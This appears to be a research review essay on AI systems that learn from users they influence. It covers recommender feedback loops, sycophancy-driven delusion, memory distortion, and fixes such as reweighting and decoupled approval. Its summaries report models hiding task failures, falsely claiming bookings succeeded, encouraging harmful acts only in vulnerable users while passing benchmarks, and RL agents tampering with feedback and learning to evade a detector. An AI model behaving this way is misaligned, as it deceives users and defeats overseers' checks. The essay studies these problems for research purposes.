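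In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), only the assistant knows a certain fact and only the person knows the goal. The person's correction depends on the goal and on what they believe about the fact, so the assistant needs to allow for both when interpreting it. If the assistant acts without asking, it doesn't see what the person chose to do that round, so it can't learn from that choice.

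Recent experiments suggest that this problem occurs in practice. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models on tasks where obstacles kept them from doing what the user had asked. The models typically concealed their failure, for example by guessing a result, and instructions against this helped only a little. This behaviour matches deceptive inflation, but the tests don't show that raters with partial views caused it.

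In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing the cause. They trained chatbots to advise simulated customers who couldn't see the products' specifications. A purchase that failed the customer's requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on its price. When customers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below zero. One chatbot falsely told a customer that two products had the screen resolution they wanted.

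The researchers then simulated what would happen after each purchase and showed the customer the outcome before asking for a rating. The true score now rose during training and ended above zero. People in an online study also made better choices with the chatbots trained this way and were more satisfied. The theory of Lang and colleagues concerns what the system has already done, whereas the customers in this experiment were mainly mistaken about what would happen after they bought something. Another language model supplied the ratings used in training.

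Seeing an outcome corrects a person's mistakes only about the things it reveals. Someone who tastes the tea finds out what was in the cup, but not whether there was coffee in the cupboard. When Liang and colleagues gave the simulated customers limited information about the outcome, a gap remained between the customers' satisfaction and the true score. Fuller information closed that gap.

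## What happens when deployed systems learn from people they influence?

Developers retrain recommender systems and chatbots on records of what millions of users did, including behaviour that an earlier version of the system helped to produce. If a film service puts a film at the top of the page and many people watch it, the next version learns that the film is popular and puts it at the top again. Some viewers would have searched for the film anyway and others watched it because it was at the top, but the log records both groups in the same way.

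### Recommenders that learn from their own recommendations

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates this loop in communities of 100 users whose tastes never change. In each round, every user chooses one item based on how much they expect to like it and how high it is in the list. Users choose the tenth item over the first only if it is worth more than six times as much to them.

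They paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how much their choices overlapped. When the recommender was trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above what perfect recommendations would have produced, then fell back. When it was retrained every round, the overlap kept growing, but users didn't get more enjoyment from their choices. Those who did worst tended to be those whose choices had converged most. Since tastes were fixed, the convergence came entirely from what the recommender showed, although in its logs people's tastes would appear to have become more alike.

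The loop also distorts tests of new recommenders. Researchers often check how well a new method predicts people's past choices, but those people were choosing from lists made by an earlier method, so the test favours methods that resemble the earlier one.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied the case where users' tastes change. They trained a neural network on past recommendation lists and users' choices to estimate each user's current preferences, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. The network could then simulate how preferences would develop under a recommender not yet deployed.

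Researchers also trained recommenders with a penalty for shifting users' preferences. The penalty was based on how those preferences compared with the ones users had at the start and the ones they would have developed if shown items at random. The table gives the total value of the items that simulated users chose, judged by each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
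|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty, trained only on the network's simulated users | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

The first recommender pushed users towards preferences that were easy to satisfy, so it scored well only when judged by the preferences it had produced. The penalty favours high scores in the last two columns, so improvement there is expected. The last row is more informative because it shows that a designer could train such a recommender without experimenting on the people it would serve. But the researchers deliberately built a world in which changing people's preferences benefited the recommender, and these results don't show how often that is true of real services.

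### Field experiments

A field experiment on a Chinese short-video platform shows the loop in real users. In 2022 the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling people to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked these videos higher for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, stopping for each user once they had received one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18 per cent of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the second. During the campaign week, late-night use in the first group rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign.

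Luo and colleagues explain this as accidental exploration. The recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The reminders revealed their interest, and the recommender then showed them more. The random assignment shows that the campaign caused the rise, but not whether the recommender had discovered an existing interest or created one.

Netflix ran a larger test of its recommender for 60 days in early 2025, keeping some subscribers on an old version while others received every update. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), who all worked for Netflix, analysed the results for about 8.56 million subscribers. With the updates, viewing hours rose by 0.37 per cent, and a standard index of how concentrated plays were on a few titles fell by 1.2 per cent. Viewing moved from the biggest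 hits towards moderately popular titles.

This result may be compatible with the simulated homogenisation, because the two studies measured different things. Aridor and colleagues measured how evenly viewing was spread over titles, whereas Chaney and colleagues mainly measured how similar users' choices were. In the simulations, two recommenders could make users' choices equally similar but spread them over items very differently. Both groups at Netflix also had a recommender that learned from its users, so the experiment shows that newer versions can reduce concentration but doesn't show what would happen without the feedback loop.

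Users who know a recommender is influencing them can sometimes limit the change in their opinions by consuming less of what it offers. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) proves this for a mathematical model.

### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Chatbot developers can also train models on users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what this might teach a model by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on ratings from simulated users. In most of the tests, a copy of the same model simulated the users.

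In one test, the user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from travelling. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated it well if it agreed, so it learned to encourage them.

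Few real people would reward such answers, so the researchers ran the therapy test again with only 2 per cent of users doing so. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from the descriptions of their character and encouraged only them. A random sample of 100 conversations would include, on average, two with such users. The chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

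The remedies tested worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples helped little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the lies in the booking test, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder for the second model to detect. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after training on such ratings.

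The experiments involved no real users, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, so the results don't show how common the problem is. But at least one company has had a milder version of it. According to *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), OpenAI withdrew a model update in 2025 because it agreed with users too readily, and attributed this partly to giving too much weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

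That paper also describes how such agreement, known as sycophancy, could arise even if users only want accurate answers. Suppose users are more likely to check answers that surprise them. Checking tends to expose an unreliable model, so such a model does better by keeping its answers close to what users already believe. If users checked every answer equally often, it would do better by exaggerating, because an answer far from what the user expected suggests that the model is well informed.

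### People and models echoing each other

Training on users' opinions can also create a feedback loop between a model and a whole population. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model that learns from people's beliefs and gives them back a summary, which they treat as independent evidence. Each person then counts their own opinion twice, because the summary already includes it, and becomes more confident. The model learns from these more confident opinions, and the cycle repeats.

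Suppose N − 1 people and one AI model are all estimating the same quantity. Let λ₁ be the weight the model gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the model's. When confidence passes from the model to everyone and back again, it is multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is above 1, the weight of old opinions grows exponentially, while each new observation adds only a fixed amount. New observations soon stop mattering, and everyone settles on a wrong value. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. With 100 people, the group settles on a wrong value if both weights are above 0.1. But the proof doesn't show how wrong that value will be. The final value depends mostly on the earliest observations, which in a large group may average out close to the truth.

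Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation with 100 copies of a language model. Each copy held an opinion on a controversial question and repeatedly consulted an "authority" whose only information was the group's opinions. The group moved close to one extreme on all four questions tested. The same model also played the authority, so the model's own tendencies may have contributed to the shift.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in a year of real ChatGPT conversations with 167,062 users. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were on morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the most active users, variety fell after updates on all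 six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops happened.

### Agreeable chatbots and careful reasoners

The deluded assistant mistakes its own guess for an expert's informed choice. A person can make a similar mistake within a single conversation, by treating a reply as independent evidence about the world when their own opinion helped to select it. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, with a user who updates perfectly by Bayes' rule.

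The user starts out thinking a true view and a false view are equally likely. Each round, they state one of the two, chosen at random according to their current belief. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each of which supports the true view with probability 0.6. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the view the user just stated, and makes something up if necessary.

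A user who thinks the chatbot is impartial treats each fact it reports as favouring the view it supports by odds of 3 to 2. The user becomes 99 per cent sure of the false view after hearing 12 more facts for it than against it. In 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds each, users almost never became this sure with an impartial chatbot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, users became this sure significantly more often than with the impartial chatbot.

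Preventing the chatbot from making things up reduced the problem but didn't solve it, because the chatbot could still choose which true fact to report. When the user states the false view, there is a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.6² = 0.64) that at least one of the two facts supports it, whereas an impartial chatbot would report a supporting fact only 40 per cent of the time. If the chatbot selects every reply this way, it will on average push a user who gives the false view a probability above about 0.71 further towards it.

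Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how often it was. These users were misled much less often, but when between 10 and 50 per cent of the replies were sycophantic, they were still misled more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates the sycophancy was easier to detect. Selected true facts misled these users more than made-up ones, probably because selection is harder to notice.

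Someone who starts at even odds, with correct assumptions about the source of the evidence, will become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood at most once in 99 times. For the informed users, this mathematical limit applies to the average over all the rates of sycophancy they consider possible. So when the uninformed users go wrong half the time, they do so because of their false assumption about the chatbot, not because of Bayes' rule. Even a small risk can matter for a widely used product. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people.

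This work responds to almost 300 documented cases of people developing extreme beliefs during long chatbot conversations. These cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is or how often sycophancy caused it. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) presents a follow-up model that also accounts for a user's liking for flattery. In this model, the user's opinion can flip between a realistic and a delusional state.

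*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a chatbot's agreement with a user's false claims as giving the user's word too much weight as evidence. If the user also gives the chatbot's word too much weight, both can become more confident without either learning anything new.

### Assistants that remember

Many assistants now store what they learn about a user and use it in later conversations, so an early mistake can last. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether stored opinions or personal details distort answers that should be neutral. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that a remembered choice may no longer apply, even if it made sense at the time.

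*Remembered as Brief* (2026) shows that stored preferences can also change what users learn. Five models received a preference that the user had stated, that the model had inferred, or that someone had planted in a web page. In all three cases, models left important information out of later answers, usually without saying so. Two models saved the planted preference every time and then omitted critical points from most of their answers. On questions that depended on the user's own values, two models chose for the user without explaining the trade-off in 80 to 95 per cent of answers after a planted preference, but never when their memory was neutral.

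If an assistant shortens an answer by leaving out a warning, a user who doesn't know the warning is missing can't object. If the assistant then treats the user's silence as evidence that they like short answers, it will become more confident in a preference they may never have had.

Better record-keeping helps with preferences that change. In one detailed case in *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a memory that kept an updated summary and crossed out old preferences served a user better than one that searched through past records. *HabitusMem* (2026) goes further and stores probabilities for what the user currently wants. But its formula for a user's behaviour, P(o | z), depends only on z, the user's current preferences and circumstances. If a user finishes a cup of tea, an assistant using this formula has to interpret that the same way whether the user made the tea or the assistant served it, unless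 the assistant counts the serving as part of the user's circumstances.

### Recording probabilities and reweighting

One correction is to choose actions partly at random, record the probability of each, and give more weight to responses to unlikely actions.

Suppose an assistant serves 1,000 people, of whom 600 want tea and 400 want coffee. It has learned from their past orders to serve tea with probability 0.9 to those who want tea and 0.2 to those who want coffee. Everyone else gets coffee. As before, people finish 95 per cent of the drinks they want and 60 per cent of the drinks they don't.

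The assistant serves tea to 540 people who want it, who finish 513 cups, and to 80 who don't, who finish 48. It then divides each finished cup by the probability with which it had served that drink to that person:

513/0.9 + 48/0.2 = 570 + 240 = 810

| | Tea | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Cups served | 620 | 380 |
| Cups finished | 561 | 340 |
| Share of served cups finished | 90% | 89% |
| Reweighted estimate if everyone were served this drink | 81% | 74% |

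The two drinks look about equally popular in the raw figures, because the assistant served each mostly to people who liked it. The reweighted figures are estimates of how often people would finish each drink if the assistant served it to everyone. Each finished tea from the group that rarely gets it counts as five, to make up for the people in that group who got coffee.

Chaney and colleagues briefly tried reweighting in their simulations and found that it could make users' choices less alike and more enjoyable. They advise services to at least record what their recommenders showed, so that later researchers can separate the recommenders' influence from people's tastes.

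The method works only if the recorded probabilities are right and every option has some chance of being chosen, and it becomes unreliable when that chance is small. If the assistant served each person coffee with probability 0.1, its estimate for coffee would typically be off by about 8 percentage points. At a probability of 0.01, each finished cup would count as 100, and the typical error would be about 27 points.

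Reweighting also cannot undo a change in people's tastes, because the weights correct only for which drink each person got that morning. Suppose a month of tea has turned 100 of the 400 coffee-wanters into tea-wanters. The estimate for tea would rise from 81 to 84.5 per cent, which is correct for these people as they are now but not as they were before the month began.

### Exploring at random and holding users out

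Random exploration ensures that a system tries every option. If an assistant that always serves tea tosses a coin on one morning in ten to choose between tea and coffee, it will serve coffee on 5 per cent of mornings and can learn from the responses. But someone who wants tea will get the wrong drink on those mornings. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that engagement at Netflix would fall by 16 per cent if all recommendations were random, so a service has good reason to randomise only a few. Exploration can also change what people like, as the sleep reminders may have done.

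A service can measure its influence by holding some users out, as Netflix did when it kept a group on the old version. Users must be assigned at random, and the held-out group must not be affected by what the others do. The result also depends on what the held-out users get. Because Netflix's group still had the old version, the experiment measured the effect of two months of updates, not of having a recommender at all.

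Held-out users can help reveal lasting changes. After the experiment, the service could give both groups the same recommendations and see whether they still behaved differently. The short-video experiment didn't quite do this. The platform stopped promoting the reminders, but each user's feed still depended on what the recommender had learned about them, so part of the lasting difference may have come from the feed rather than from changes in the users. A feed that ignored everyone's history would separate the two. Even then, the service couldn't distinguish changed tastes from newly discovered ones, or restore anyone's old tastes.

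### Asking about a different action

Decoupled approval addresses the case where an action distorts the feedback on itself. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, describe a training step that works as follows:

- The agent draws an action from its current policy and carries it out.
- It independently draws a second action from the same policy, and asks a supervisor how good that action would be in the same situation.
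- It makes the second action more or less likely, depending on the answer.

Suppose a kitchen assistant can either make tea, which deserves a rating of 1, or flatter the person, which deserves 0. Flattery puts the person in such a good mood that they add 3 to their next rating. If the assistant asks the person to rate what it has just done, flattery gets 3 and tea gets 1, so the assistant learns to flatter.

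Now suppose the assistant asks about an independently chosen action, and currently flatters half the time. The good mood adds an average of 1.5 to each rating, so tea gets 2.5 and flattery gets 1.5. The difference is 1, as it should be, and the assistant learns to make tea.

This works because the distortion is the same whichever action the assistant asks about. If flattery made people overrate only flattery, then flattery would average 1.5 and tea would average 1, so the assistant would still learn to flatter. It would learn to make tea only if it started out flattering less than a third of the time. Uesato and colleagues think their method may often work in such cases if actions that inflate their own ratings are rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

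One experiment used a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks represented the feedback, and agents could move the blocks to give themselves a higher score.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Learns from approval of its own action | 18% | 13.4 |
| Learns from approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
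| Receives feedback it can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval of single actions, which gave the agent no reason to set up later chances to tamper. Asking about a separate action reduced tampering further, to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. The researchers also penalised standard agents whenever a trained detector flagged tampering, but those agents learned to avoid detection and tampered in 84 per cent of episodes.

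The approval in these tests came from a pre-trained network that had already learned how good each action was. A real supervisor would have to judge actions that nobody had carried out, including their long-term effects. The method also can't correct a supervisor who sincerely prefers the wrong thing. A user who likes being agreed with will approve of an agreeable reply whether or not the chatbot has given one.

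Lasting changes in taste cause the same difficulty. If a month of drinking tea has made someone more generous with all their ratings, decoupled approval will cancel the effect. But it won't cancel a new preference for tea over coffee, because the person will rate tea higher whichever drink the assistant asks about.
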